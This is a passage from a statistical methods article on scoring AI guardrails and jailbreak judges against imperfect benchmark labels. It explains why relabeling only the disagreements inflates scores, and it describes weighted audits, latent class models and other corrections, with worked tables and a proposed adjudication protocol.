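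These figures count any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, and a third of the items came from the group on which people disagreed most, so some of the answers counted as errors are defensible readings. But a test with more definite answers shows a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

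A resolver and a guardrail can be much more closely related than these models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Many guardrails are fine-tuned versions of a general model, so using another version of the same model as the resolver is risky.

Training labels can also link the adjudicator to the classifier. *Protect* (2025), which presents a guardrail for businesses, used a teacher model to relabel its training data. The teacher changed about 21% of the labels and wrote the explanations used in training. The new labels may well be better, but if the same teacher later adjudicated disagreements over the guardrail's test results, it would tend to confirm whatever it had taught the guardrail.

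Shared instructions have a similar effect. If a policy contains an ambiguous sentence, a classifier and a resolver that both rely on the policy may misapply that sentence in the same way. HaloGuard's developers, for example, used the guardrail's own written policy, which they call its constitution, in their recheck.

Human labels can reveal some of these systematic errors. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) modeled how the ratings of six model judges differed from human ratings, and used a small set of human labels to reduce the differences. For a resolver, those labels would have to include items on which it agrees with the classifier, because their shared mistakes are among those items.

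### Label errors and policy differences

An adjudicator who overturns a label may have found a mistake or may only be applying different rules. Suppose a developer is building a guardrail for a pharmacy's chatbot, and a benchmark whose policy forbids specific medical advice has labeled three prompts "harmful".

| Prompt | Under the benchmark's policy | Under the pharmacy's policy |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Safe | Safe |
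| "How much ibuprofen can an adult take in a day?" | Harmful | Safe |
| "What are the best camera settings for capturing moving trains?" | Depends on where the user is standing | Depends on where the user is standing |

The first label is an error, and any competent resolver should change it. The second is correct under the policy that produced it, so changing it means applying a different policy. The third prompt comes from a benchmark that Barrios and Barrios examined, where it appears with a photograph. The request is safe if the user is looking down on a rail yard and unsafe if the user is on the track. A resolver who sees only the text can't tell whether the label is right.

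There is a good case for rescoring a guardrail under the developer's own policy. As Sandoval and Topcu point out, what a classifier learned to flag may differ from what a particular deployer prohibits. For the pharmacy, the score under its own policy is more useful, because blocking questions about doses doesn't help it and a benchmark that rewards such blocking could lead it to buy the wrong product.

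But that score belongs to a new benchmark, so nobody can fairly compare it with the scores other guardrails earned on the old labels. The developer has also written the benchmark used to test its own product. The new policy must also apply to every item. If the developer relabels only the disputed dose questions, the guardrail gets credit for matching either policy, as it did with the villains' speeches.

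A developer can reasonably publish both scores under separate names, one for the benchmark's policy and one for its own. The second score is more convincing if the developer settled its policy before looking at the guardrail's errors. Otherwise, the developer could unconsciously resolve every ambiguity in the guardrail's favor.

Some newer benchmarks attach a policy to each item, so a resolver can call a label wrong without arguing over whose rules apply. *UniGuard* (2026) describes two: PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether an AI agent's actions break a stated rule, and DynaBench, where the policy can change from one example to the next. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains and tests a guardrail under five policies, because most benchmarks for such systems use only one.

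Even then, the resolver may apply only a rough version of the policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether a response breaks written rules. The system uses a five-page condensed version of a 53-page safety standard, and it automatically passes any response that contains a stock refusal phrase. This shortcut saves money, but it would also pass a response that refuses in the first sentence and complies in the second. A jailbreak judge that used the same shortcut would make the same mistake, and the resolver would confirm it.

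The wording of the question can also shift the labels. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. The ratings for others were consistently higher. In their comments, annotators also objected to frightening distortions and other features that the harm categories didn't cover. If a policy doesn't specify to whom an image must be "harmful", annotators have to decide for themselves, and a resolver may decide differently.

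### Items on which careful people disagree

Careful people sometimes disagree even when the policy is clear enough. Suppose 60% of qualified annotators would call a prompt harmful and 40% would call it safe. One of these annotators supplies the benchmark's label, and another acts as resolver if the classifier's output differs from that label.

If the classifier flags the prompt, the original label matches 60% of the time. The other 40% of cases go to the adjudicator, who agrees with the classifier 60% of the time, so flagging counts as correct in 84% of cases. By the same reasoning, letting the prompt through counts as correct in 64% of cases. Either answer is therefore more likely than not to count as correct. If a fresh annotator had relabeled the prompt regardless of the classifier's output, the chances would have been 60% for flagging it and 40% for letting it through.

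Contested items can also make a model look better than the people who disagree about them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined this with ratings of computer code and related texts. One dataset has 1,163 short summaries of code, each rated by three people. On the summaries where all three gave different scores for content, the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero on a scale where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median score was between 0.41 and 0.45. This difference does not by itself show that the model understood the human consensus better than the raters did.

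He and colleagues then put a human in the model's place. They set aside one of the three raters, picked the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the third against them. The third rater also appeared to beat the other two, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same test was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Choosing items because two raters disagree guarantees that those two will agree poorly, so any other rater, human or model, looks good by comparison.

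A model can also appear better than people partly because it is compared with the raters' median, while people are compared with one another. On contested ratings of how well a message explains a code change, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the median, while the six raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues instead compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all items, the best judge from each of the original studies scored below this kind of human baseline, although the difference could have been chance for one of the three datasets. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

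The same control would be useful for disagreement-only relabeling. A developer may report that the resolver sided with its classifier in half of the disputes. That alone is not strong evidence against the labels, because a second annotator exactly as careful as the first could get the same result. Suppose this annotator agrees with the labels on 93% of items, and a third person settles the rest, siding with each annotator equally often. The second annotator's score then rises from 93% to 96.5%. Putting a human through the same procedure would show how much of a classifier's improvement comes from the procedure itself.

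## Statistical corrections and what each assumes

An evaluator who has relabeled only the disagreements still doesn't know how many of the items that both the classifier and the benchmark label safe are actually harmful, or how many of those that both label harmful are actually safe. Depending on the statistical correction, the evaluator guesses these two numbers, estimates them from a sample, or deduces them from an assumption about how the classifier's errors are related to the benchmark's.

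Tables A and B make it easy to compare the results, because the classifier's true detection rate is 80% and its true specificity 90% in both. Here are the two benchmarks sorted by what an evaluator can see:

| | Table A: items | Table A: truly harmful | Table B: items | Table B: truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labeled harmful ("jointly flagged") | 294 | 288 | 346 | 310 |
| Flagged, labeled safe | 86 | 32 | 34 | 10 |
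| Let through, labeled harmful | 126 | 72 | 74 | 50 |
| Let through, labeled safe ("jointly safe") | 494 | 8 | 546 | 30 |

Relabeling the disagreements reveals the harmful counts in the two middle rows. Those in the first and last rows stay hidden.

### Bounds that need no new labels

The cheapest correction is to try out different values for the hidden counts. Let $C$ be the number of catches and $M$ the number of misses after relabeling. Let $N_h$ be the number of jointly flagged items and $N_s$ the number of jointly safe ones. If a share $x$ of the jointly flagged items is really safe, and a share $y$ of the jointly safe items is really harmful, then

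$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{C - xN_h}{C - xN_h + M + yN_s}$$

In Table B, $C$ is 356 and $M$ is 50. If $x$ and $y$ could take any value, the detection rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 87.7%. The lower figure would require every agreement to be a shared error, so the evaluator has to decide which error rates are plausible. These are the detection rates for a few of them:

| Table B | No jointly safe items harmful | 3% harmful | 6% harmful |
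|---|---|---|---|
| No jointly flagged items safe | 87.7% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| 6% safe | 87.0% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| 12% safe | 86.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |

Hidden harmful items change the detection rate much more than shared false alarms do, while the reverse is true for specificity. Over the same range of error rates, Table A's detection rate runs from 74.1% to 81.9%. This range and Table B's both contain the true 80%, but only because the assumed limits were wide enough. If the evaluator of Table B had assumed that at most 3% of the jointly safe items were harmful, the range would have gone no lower than 82.6% and missed the true rate.

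It can be more informative to work backward and ask how many hidden harmful items would cancel the reported gain. If the raw detection rate is $R$ and there are no shared false alarms, that number is

$$h^* = C\,\frac{1-R}{R} - M$$

For Table A, the number is 68 of the 494 jointly safe items, or 13.7%. For Table B, it is 26 of 546, or 4.8%, and it drops to 18 if 36 of the jointly flagged items are safe. A reader may well doubt that 13.7% of the jointly safe items are harmful but find 4.8% believable. In the first example of 1,000 prompts, 14 of 760 were enough. Developers and skeptical readers can calculate this number in a minute from the published counts.

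### Auditing a random sample of the agreements

An evaluator who can collect more labels does not have to guess how many of the agreements are wrong. The FDA accepts a design in which the evaluator adjudicates all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then weights each sampled item by the number of items it represents.

Let $N_{ik}$ be the number of items in each of the four cells, where $i$ is 1 if the classifier flagged the item and 0 if not, and $k$ is 1 if the label is "harmful" and 0 if it is "safe". The evaluator adjudicates $n_{ik}$ items, chosen at random from each cell, and finds $h_{ik}$ of them harmful. Then

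$$\widehat{Se} = \frac{\sum_k N_{1k}\,h_{1k}/n_{1k}}{\sum_i\sum_k N_{ik}\,h_{ik}/n_{ik}}, \qquad \widehat{Sp} = \frac{\sum_k N_{0k}\,(n_{0k}-h_{0k})/n_{0k}}{\sum_i\sum_k N_{ik}\,(n_{ik}-h_{ik})/n_{ik}}$$

The weight $N_{ik}/n_{ik}$ is the inverse of an item's chance of being sampled. Disagreements have a weight of 1, because the evaluator adjudicates all of them.

If the evaluator of Table B audits 100 items from each agreement cell, each jointly flagged item in the sample represents 3.46 items and each jointly safe one represents 5.46. On average, the evaluator finds 89.6 harmful items in the first sample and 5.5 in the second, which scale up to 310 and 30. The detection rate is then 320 of 400, or 80%. The same audit gives 80% on average for Table A. This method doesn't assume that the classifier and the labels err independently, because the evaluator counts their shared errors directly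 in the samples.

A single audit can still be well off. It could easily find as few as 1 harmful item among the 100 jointly safe items, or as many as 10, which would put the estimated detection rate at about 85% or 75%, respectively. The jointly flagged sample adds little to the uncertainty about the detection rate, but it accounts for most of the uncertainty about specificity. The whole exercise takes 308 adjudications. Using them on a simple random sample of the benchmark instead would make the margin of error for the detection rate about a third wider.

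Hawkins and colleagues developed Meier's suggestion into a method of this kind in 1999, published in a journal in 2001. They derived the estimates and their margins of error and worked through an invented study of 3,000 patients. The new test detected 1,800 of the 2,000 patients who were positive on the reference, an apparent sensitivity of 90%. A perfect resolver then tested 200 patients from each of the four cells. The corrected sensitivity was 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Relabeling only the disagreements would have given 98.6% on the same numbers. The audit took 800 resolver tests, whereas comparing the new test directly with the resolver would have taken about 1,450 for the same precision.

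In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) call for further research to establish whether relabeling a sample of the agreements removes the bias or only reduces it. It does remove the selection bias if the sample is random and the weights are correct, since this is ordinary stratified sampling, but it doesn't correct the resolver's own errors.

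Those errors can greatly distort the audit's estimate. Suppose the resolver is right on 90% of harmful items and 90% of safe ones, and errs independently of the classifier. For Table B, the audit would then give a detection rate of 70% on average, the same as Table A's raw score, because the resolver's verdicts are as inaccurate as the labels they replace. With a resolver who is right 98% of the time, the estimate would be 77.9%. An audit is therefore worthwhile only if the resolver is considerably more accurate than the benchmark.

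### When people reviewed mostly the flagged items

Many teams have reviews that nobody designed as a sample. A platform's moderators may have read everything the classifier flagged and only a little of what it let through. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for this kind of partial verification in 1983. They start from the share of harmful items among those the moderators reviewed, separately for flagged and unflagged items, and apply each share to all the items of that kind:

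$$Se = \frac{P(\text{flag})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{flag})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flag}) + P(\text{no flag})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no flag})}$$

The classifier flags 380 items and lets 620 through in both tables. Suppose moderators review all 380 flagged items and a random 62 of the others. They find 320 harmful items among the flagged and, on average, 8 among the unflagged. From the reviewed items alone, the platform would report a detection rate of 320 out of 328, or 97.6%, and a specificity of 54 out of 114, or 47.4%. The correction scales the 8 up to 80 and the 54 up to 540, which gives the true detection rate of 80% and specificity of 90%. It doesn't use the benchmark's labels, so it works equally well for Tables A and B. The weighted audit applies the same idea to four cells instead of two.

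The correction assumes that whether moderators reviewed an item depended only on the classifier's output or on other recorded factors that the platform can adjust for. If the 62 unflagged items came from user complaints, they would probably be harmful far more often than other unflagged items. If 24 of them were harmful, the formula would give 240 misses instead of 80 and a detection rate of 57%.

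Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 48 methods that fill in missing verdicts or correct for their absence. Some handle the harder case in which the chance of verification depends on the unknown truth. Medical researchers had applied only a few of these methods.

### Rare harm

Sampling works less well when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor screens a million conversations and a second model supplies the reference labels. The two agree that nearly all the conversations are safe. The team audits 3,000 of these and finds nothing harmful.

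If a share $p$ of the jointly safe conversations were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 3,000 would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, or about $e^{-3000p}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about one in a thousand. The audit is therefore compatible with roughly 1,000 harmful conversations that both models missed. If the team had confirmed 400 catches and 100 misses among the other conversations, the detection rate would be 80% if both models missed no harmful conversations, but about 27% (400 out of 1,500) if they both missed 1,000. Specificity would hardly change, because 1,000 conversations are a tiny share of a million.

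Standard formulas can treat a cell as if it contained no positive cases just because the resolver found none in the sample. For example, the variance that Hawkins and colleagues calculate for each cell is zero in that case. An evaluator should use an exact upper confidence limit for such a cell.

Ruling out even 100 hidden cases would require auditing about 30,000 conversations. Evaluators can usually reduce the number of audits by grouping the jointly safe conversations by how suspicious they look to another model and sampling the suspicious ones more heavily. Suppose that the 100 most suspicious of the 546 jointly safe items in Table B contain 24 of the 30 hidden harmful ones. If the evaluator audits 60 of those 100 and 40 of the other 446, and weights the results to account for the different sampling rates, the margin of error on the number of hidden harmful items is about a quarter smaller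 than with a simple random sample of 100. The less suspicious group still needs some auditing, because the other model may miss the same kinds of harmful conversations as the classifier.

### If the accuracy of the labels is known

The publisher of a benchmark may have measured how often its labels are wrong. There is an old correction for this situation that needs no new labels. Let $s$ be the classifier's detection rate and $c$ its specificity, and let $a$ and $b$ be those of the reference labels. As before, $\pi$ is the share of items that are truly harmful. If the classifier and the labels err independently, the shares of items flagged by the classifier ($t$), by the labels ($r$) and by both ($j$) are

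$$t=\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-c), \qquad r=\pi a+(1-\pi)(1-b)$$

$$j=\pi sa+(1-\pi)(1-c)(1-b)$$

Multiplying $t$ by $1-b$ and subtracting it from $j$ removes the safe items and leaves $\pi s(a+b-1)$. Subtracting $1-b$ from $r$ leaves $\pi(a+b-1)$. Dividing the first result by the second gives

$$s=\frac{j-(1-b)t}{r-(1-b)}$$

The labels' detection rate cancels out, so an evaluator needs to know only the labels' specificity. The corresponding formula for the classifier's specificity needs only the labels' detection rate. For Table A, $j$ is 0.294, $t$ is 0.380, $r$ is 0.420 and $b$ is 0.9, and the formula gives 0.256/0.320, or 80%.

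For Table B only $j$ changes, to 0.346, and the formula gives 96%, which is further from the truth than the raw 82.4% or the relabeled 87.7%. The formula assumes that an accurate classifier is the only reason for so much agreement, but much of it comes from shared errors. In *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy using a "fuzzy gold standard"*, Phelps and Hutson (1995) proposed two ways to correct the underestimate that independent errors cause, and examined the risk that these corrections would worsen the overestimate from dependent errors.

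Table B contains an impossible result. A detection rate of 96% would mean that the classifier caught 385 harmful items, but it flagged only 380 items in total. The corresponding specificity is 100.8%. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong, but a weaker correlation could have produced a wrong figure that looked reasonable.

In *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022), Sherwin derives equivalent formulas step by step and traces earlier versions to Gart and Buck and to Staquet and colleagues. He considers independence reasonable if, for example, the two tests work by different mechanisms. A guardrail and a language model that labeled the benchmark usually work by similar ones. In one of Sherwin's examples, which has 110 patients and a reference with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, he gives the new test's corrected specificity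 as 1.00. His formula yields 1.015, so the example's numbers cannot all be right if the errors are independent.

Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its sensitivity was 59.2% against a reference standard of the radiologists' consensus, supplemented by later scans and clinical findings where available. The team recalculated the sensitivity for nine combinations of assumed accuracy for this reference standard and used impossible results as a check on those assumptions. Six combinations produced negative counts, which are impossible, and the other three gave sensitivities between 59.6% and 72.8%.

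One study of stroke-detection software concludes that the reference standard must have detected more than about 98% of strokes. If the reference had missed more, the software would have caught some of them, and these would appear as false positives, but there were only two. This reasoning holds only if the software and the reference make independent errors. If both missed the same small strokes, those strokes would not appear in the data, and the reference could be much less sensitive than 98%.

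Independence is particularly doubtful when two readers judge the same material. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, extend the correction to allow for disagreement among the people who interpret the results, and apply it to recordings of brain activity that specialists read with and then without the patient's medical information. Depending on the accuracy they assume for the first reading, the estimated specificity of the second ranges from 64% to 81%. But both readings used the same recording, so anything misleading in it could fool both specialists. The same could happen to two annotators who read the same ambiguous prompt.

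When harm is rare, a small error in the labels' assumed specificity can also change the corrected estimate a lot. With the same accuracies as in Table A but only 200 harmful items among 10,000, the formula still gives 80% if the evaluator knows that the labels' specificity is 90%. If the evaluator assumes 91%, the estimate drops to 54%. This happens because the formula divides by the small difference between the share of items labeled "harmful" and the labels' false-positive rate.

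A safer way to use the labels' known accuracy requires no assumption about independence. If the labels are right on 90% of harmful items and 90% of safe ones, and 420 of 1,000 items are labeled harmful, then 400 items are actually harmful. This means 40 harmful items must have been labeled safe, and 60 safe items labeled harmful. In Table B, resolving the disagreements reveals 10 of the 40 and 24 of the 60. The remaining 30 and 36 must be shared errors, so the detection rate is 320 out of 400, or 80%.

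The same subtraction showed how many of ImageNet's wrong labels ResNet-50 had repeated. Small errors in the assumed label accuracy change the estimate fairly little. If the evaluator of Table B believes that the labels' specificity is 91%, the estimate rises only to 80.2%. An error of two points in the labels' detection rate changes the estimate by about two points. But the label accuracy must come from an audit of the same benchmark or a very similar one, and the resolver must be accurate. Without a resolver, the label accuracy narrows Table B's detection rate only to between 71.5% and 95%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a method by Emerson and colleagues that also reports an upper and a lower bound instead of a single value.

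### Combining several imperfect labels

If the labels' accuracy is unknown, an evaluator can collect a second set. A composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, such as counting an item as harmful if either label is "harmful", or only if both are. The rule must exclude the classifier under test. Unlike disagreement-only relabeling, it applies to every item in the same way.

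Suppose a second annotator labels all the items in Tables A and B, is right on 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the safe ones, and errs independently of everyone else. The average results would be:

| Rule | Table A: detection rate / specificity | Table B: detection rate / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful if either label says so | 64.4% / 89.4% | 70.1% / 95.4% |
| Harmful only if both labels say so | 78.7% / 82.1% | 85.6% / 85.5% |
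| True value | 80.0% / 90.0% | 80.0% / 90.0% |

The "either" rule finds nearly all the harmful items but also counts many safe ones as harmful, and the classifier correctly lets most of those through. The "both" rule keeps the harmful set clean but leaves missed harmful items in the safe set. Neither rule gives good estimates of both sensitivity and specificity, even with a perfectly independent second annotator. Subtil and colleagues found the same trade-off in their main setting, where the "both" rule was much better than the "either" rule for sensitivity and worse for specificity. They recommend choosing the rule based on what is already known about the tests. For example, the "either" rule is suitable if annotators often miss harmful items but almost never label safe ones as harmful.

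### Latent class models

A latent class model treats the true label as a hidden variable instead of setting it by a fixed rule, and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often the raters agree. This estimation is impossible with only one classifier, one set of labels and one benchmark. The four cell counts must add up to the total, so they provide only three independent values, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each rater.

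In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two raters' error rates can be estimated without knowing the true labels if the same raters also judge a second population in which harm is more or less common. The two populations together provide six independent proportions, enough to estimate the six unknowns. The method assumes that each rater's accuracy is the same in both populations and that the raters err independently.

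Suppose the classifier and the labels of Table A also cover a second benchmark, where 10% of the items are harmful and the error rates are the same. The model recovers the classifier's true detection rate of 80% and specificity of 90% without anyone checking a label. If the raters behave as they do in Table B, the same model estimates a detection rate of 86.4% and a specificity of 95.7%. It also estimates that the labels are right on 97.3% of harmful items and 96.5% of safe ones, when they are right on 90% of each. All four estimates are too high because the model treats errors shared by the classifier and the labels as evidence of accuracy.

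The model's wrong answer reproduces every cell count in both benchmarks, so no test of fit could detect the error. With more raters, the evaluator can include some dependence in the model, but then has to choose the form of that dependence. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different forms of dependence all fit well but gave different sensitivities and specificities.

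Allowing for dependence can also bias the estimates. Subtil and colleagues calculated that estimates are too high when the tests' errors are positively correlated but the model assumes independence, and too low, often by a similar amount, when the errors are independent but the model assumes a positive correlation. The independence model can still be useful when the correlation is weak. When errors were correlated only among patients who had the disease, it was the best overall of the five methods they compared for almost every strength of correlation.

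The assumption that raters err independently is especially doubtful when the raters are language models. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on some wrong answers, and a latent class model that assumed independence would treat those answers as almost certainly right.

### What each method treats as the truth

The methods give very different detection rates for a classifier whose true rate is 80%:

| Method | What it treats as true | Table A | Table B |
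|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The benchmark's labels | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Disagreement-only relabeling | The resolver on disagreements, the labels elsewhere | 81.9% | 87.7% |
| Bounds (limits of 12% and 6%) | The resolver on disagreements, a guessed range elsewhere | 74.1–81.9% | 79.2–87.7% |
| Weighted random audit | The resolver | 80.0% on average | 80.0% on average |
| Known label specificity | An assumed error rate, plus independence | 80.0% | 96.3% |
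| Composite, both labels | The rule | 78.7% | 85.6% |
| Latent class model, two benchmarks | Independence and equal accuracy on both | 80.0% | 86.4% |

Newer methods for evaluating AI usually treat a small set of human labels as true and use a model's labels for everything else. The best known is prediction-powered inference. To estimate the share of harmful items, it takes the average of the model's labels $f$ over all $N$ items and corrects it with $n$ items that people have also labeled:

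$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the human label. If the model labels too many items as harmful, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. The correction allows any kind of model error, including errors correlated with the classifier's, as long as the human-labeled items are a random sample of the same data.

The same approach can correct a benchmark score, with the benchmark's labels taking the place of the model's. In Table B, the labels mark 420 items as harmful, and the classifier flags 346 of those. Correcting these counts with a random sample of accurate human labels would, on average, give 400 harmful items, 320 of them flagged, and a detection rate of 80%.

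Active inference, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, lets the evaluator label some items with a higher probability than others, typically those on which the model is uncertain. Each correction is then divided by the item's probability $q_i$ of being chosen:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i+\frac{I_i}{q_i}(y_i-f_i)\right]$$

$I_i$ is 1 if a person labeled the item and 0 otherwise. The weighted audit of Table B uses this formula, with labeling probabilities of 1 for disagreements, 100/346 for jointly flagged items and 100/546 for jointly safe ones. Disagreement-only relabeling sets the last two probabilities to zero, and the formula fails because no weight can make up for items that had no chance of being chosen.

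### Correcting the results of language-model judges

A jailbreak judge is usually a means to another number, the share of attacks that succeed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the judge counts a share $p$ of attacks as successful, and its sensitivity and specificity are $Se_J$ and $Sp_J$, the corrected share is

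$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+Sp_J-1}{Se_J+Sp_J-1}$$

The judge in their running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If it scored 1,000 attacks of which 100 had succeeded, it would report 360 successes, 90 of them real and 270 false. The formula corrects the reported success rate of 36% to the true rate of 10%. Because there is only one imperfect rater, the correction doesn't require an assumption about independence between raters.

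The judge's accuracy has to come from a human-labeled calibration set. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set in their confidence intervals. If this judge approves 30% of a very large test set, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 calibration items. They also suggest starting with about ten items of each type to learn which error the judge makes more often and where more labels would help most.

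They prefer this correction to prediction-powered inference because the calibration set may have a different share of successes from the test set. Suppose half the test items are positive but only a quarter of the calibration items are. With the same judge, prediction-powered inference gives 40% on average, while this correction gives the correct 50%. But it assumes the judge is equally accurate on both sets. If the calibration set contains crude jailbreaks and the test set contains subtle ones, the judge may miss many more of the subtle ones, and the correction will be wrong. Calibrating on a random sample of the test set avoids both problems.

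A judge does not always save human labor. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None of the judges produced a corrected estimate with lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal must exceed about 85% on both to lower the variance at all. At 90%, it does so only if the true share lies between about 17% and 83%. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, the team would do better to have people label a random sample of responses and base the estimate on those labels alone.

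Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth and assume that people have settled any disagreements by a fixed procedure. If that procedure rechecks only the items on which the judge and the first human label differ, the bias carries over into every result that relies on the judge. Suppose the classifier in Table B is a jailbreak judge, and its developer publishes the relabeled figures of 87.7% and 96.0%. Another team uses the judge on new attacks, 10% of which succeed. The judge marks 17% of them as successful. Correcting with the developer's figures lowers this to 15.5%, whereas the true figures of 80% and 90% would have lowered it to 10%.

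## An adjudication protocol for jailbreak and harm benchmarks

To get a defensible score, an evaluator has to review items from all four cells, including the two where the classifier and the label agree. Most of the steps below are established practice in diagnostic testing or in document retrieval, where researchers score search software against the judgments of fallible readers. The rest are proposals based on the arithmetic and experiments already described.

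| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Fix the policy, reviewers, sampling plan and rule for unresolved items; freeze the classifier and its threshold | Established in diagnostic testing |
| Keep error analysis for training on separate data | Established in machine learning |
| Review every item in a small set; in a large one, review all disagreements and a random sample of agreements | Established in diagnostic testing |
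| When comparing classifiers, sample from every combination of their outputs | Established in document retrieval |
| Use at least two reviewers, blind to the label and the verdict | Partly established: blinding is common, hiding the label less so |
| Mix disputed and undisputed items | Tried in document retrieval |
| Record policy differences separately from label errors | Proposal |
| Publish raw results and 95% intervals | Established in diagnostic testing |
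| Publish the number of labels reviewed and changed in each cell | Proposal |
| Score every classifier on one version of the labels | Recommended in benchmark audits |
| If participants can appeal, audit a random sample of uncontested labels | Proposal, based on experience in document retrieval |

### Before scoring

Before the team reads any of its classifier's errors, it should write the policy, name the reviewers and decide who settles their disagreements. It should also fix the sample sizes, the random seed and the treatment of items that nobody can settle, because all of these choices affect the score. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, an audit of a robot-safety leaderboard, froze the plan for every confirmatory analysis in advance. For most teams, a dated file in a public repository is enough to record the plan.

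The classifier's threshold also has to stay fixed. If a guardrail flags prompts when its estimated probability of harm is above 0.5, and the developer finds after adjudication that 0.4 would have scored better, switching to 0.4 would fit the classifier to the test labels. The team can still evaluate a later version of the guardrail on the adjudicated items, provided that each item keeps its original weight and nobody has used the items to improve the guardrail. The later version's interval will probably be wider, because some of its disagreements with the labels will be in cells that the team only sampled.

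Developers need to read their classifier's mistakes, but they should do so on data that they don't use to score it. A team with only one benchmark can split it at random, study the errors in one half and compute the score on the other.

### Choosing what to review

If the test set has only one or two thousand items, reviewing all of them is simplest, because the usual formulas then work without weights. Chen and colleagues did this for their test set of 1,992 robot plans. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's failures, enough reviews to cover a smaller benchmark completely.

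For a larger set, the team reviews all the disagreements and a random sample from each agreement cell. It must record each item's chance of selection, because the calculation uses it. Timm and colleagues' validation of a jailbreak judge shows why this matters. For the two models that were easier to attack, they drew 400 responses, of which the judge had flagged 194 as jailbreaks. After adjudication, 188 of the flagged responses and 58 of the other 206 were labeled jailbreaks, so the judge had missed 58 of 246, or 23.6%. That rate is correct for the sample, but if the judge had flagged only a fifth of all responses to attacks on those models, the same findings would imply that it missed about 54% of the jailbreaks.

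Comparing three classifiers and a label gives 16 possible combinations of verdicts for each item. The team should review all or many of the items in the 14 mixed combinations and a random sample from the two unanimous ones.

The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation of search technology, has used a similar design. Teams searched the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company, for messages relevant to a mock lawsuit. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) describes a request for messages about oil and gas drilling, for which five teams' answers divided the collection into 30 groups. The organizers sampled 2,767 of the 38,357 messages that at least one team had selected, and 3,075 of the 417,092 that no team had selected. More than half of the sample therefore came from messages that every team had rejected, where any relevant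 message they had all missed would be.

Very unequal sampling makes the estimate less stable. In another task that year, assessors read every document that any system had ranked in its top 100, but only about 550 of the 600,000 that no system had ranked in its top 10,000. Each relevant document they found in that last group added about 1,100 to the estimated total. For one topic, the organizers estimated 2,544 relevant documents, with a 95% interval from 479 to 4,608.

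### A budget of 1,000 reviews

Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 items, 1,000 of them labeled "harmful", and the classifier disagrees with 400 of the labels. The team can afford 1,000 reviews, each of which takes one item to a final verdict and involves at least two readers. After the 400 disagreements, 600 reviews remain for the agreements. Splitting them roughly in proportion to the size of the two cells might produce these results:

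| | Items | Reviewed | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labeled harmful | 800 | 100 | 95 | 8.0 | 760 |
| Flagged, labeled safe | 200 | 200 | 60 | 1.0 | 60 |
| Let through, labeled harmful | 200 | 200 | 120 | 1.0 | 120 |
| Let through, labeled safe | 3,800 | 500 | 10 | 7.6 | 76 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,000 | 285 | | 1,016 |

The estimated detection rate is 820 of 1,016, or 80.7% (±3.5 points), and the estimated specificity is 95.5% (±0.8 points). The raw scores were 80.0% and 95.0%. Relabeling only the disagreements would have raised them to 87.8% and 96.5%, both above the audit's intervals.

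The interval for the detection rate depends mostly on the ten harmful items found among the 500 jointly safe ones. Because there are so few, an exact interval is more conservative than the usual formula and extends down to about 76%. These intervals apply only to this benchmark. If the 5,000 items are a random sample of a larger population of prompts, the margin for that population is about 4.3 points.

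The best allocation depends on which score matters more and on whether the budget is for items or for readings:

| Allocation | Detection rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items: 400 disagreements, 100 jointly flagged, 500 jointly safe | ±3.5 | ±0.8 |
| 1,000 items: 400 disagreements, 300 jointly flagged, 300 jointly safe | ±4.6 | ±0.4 |
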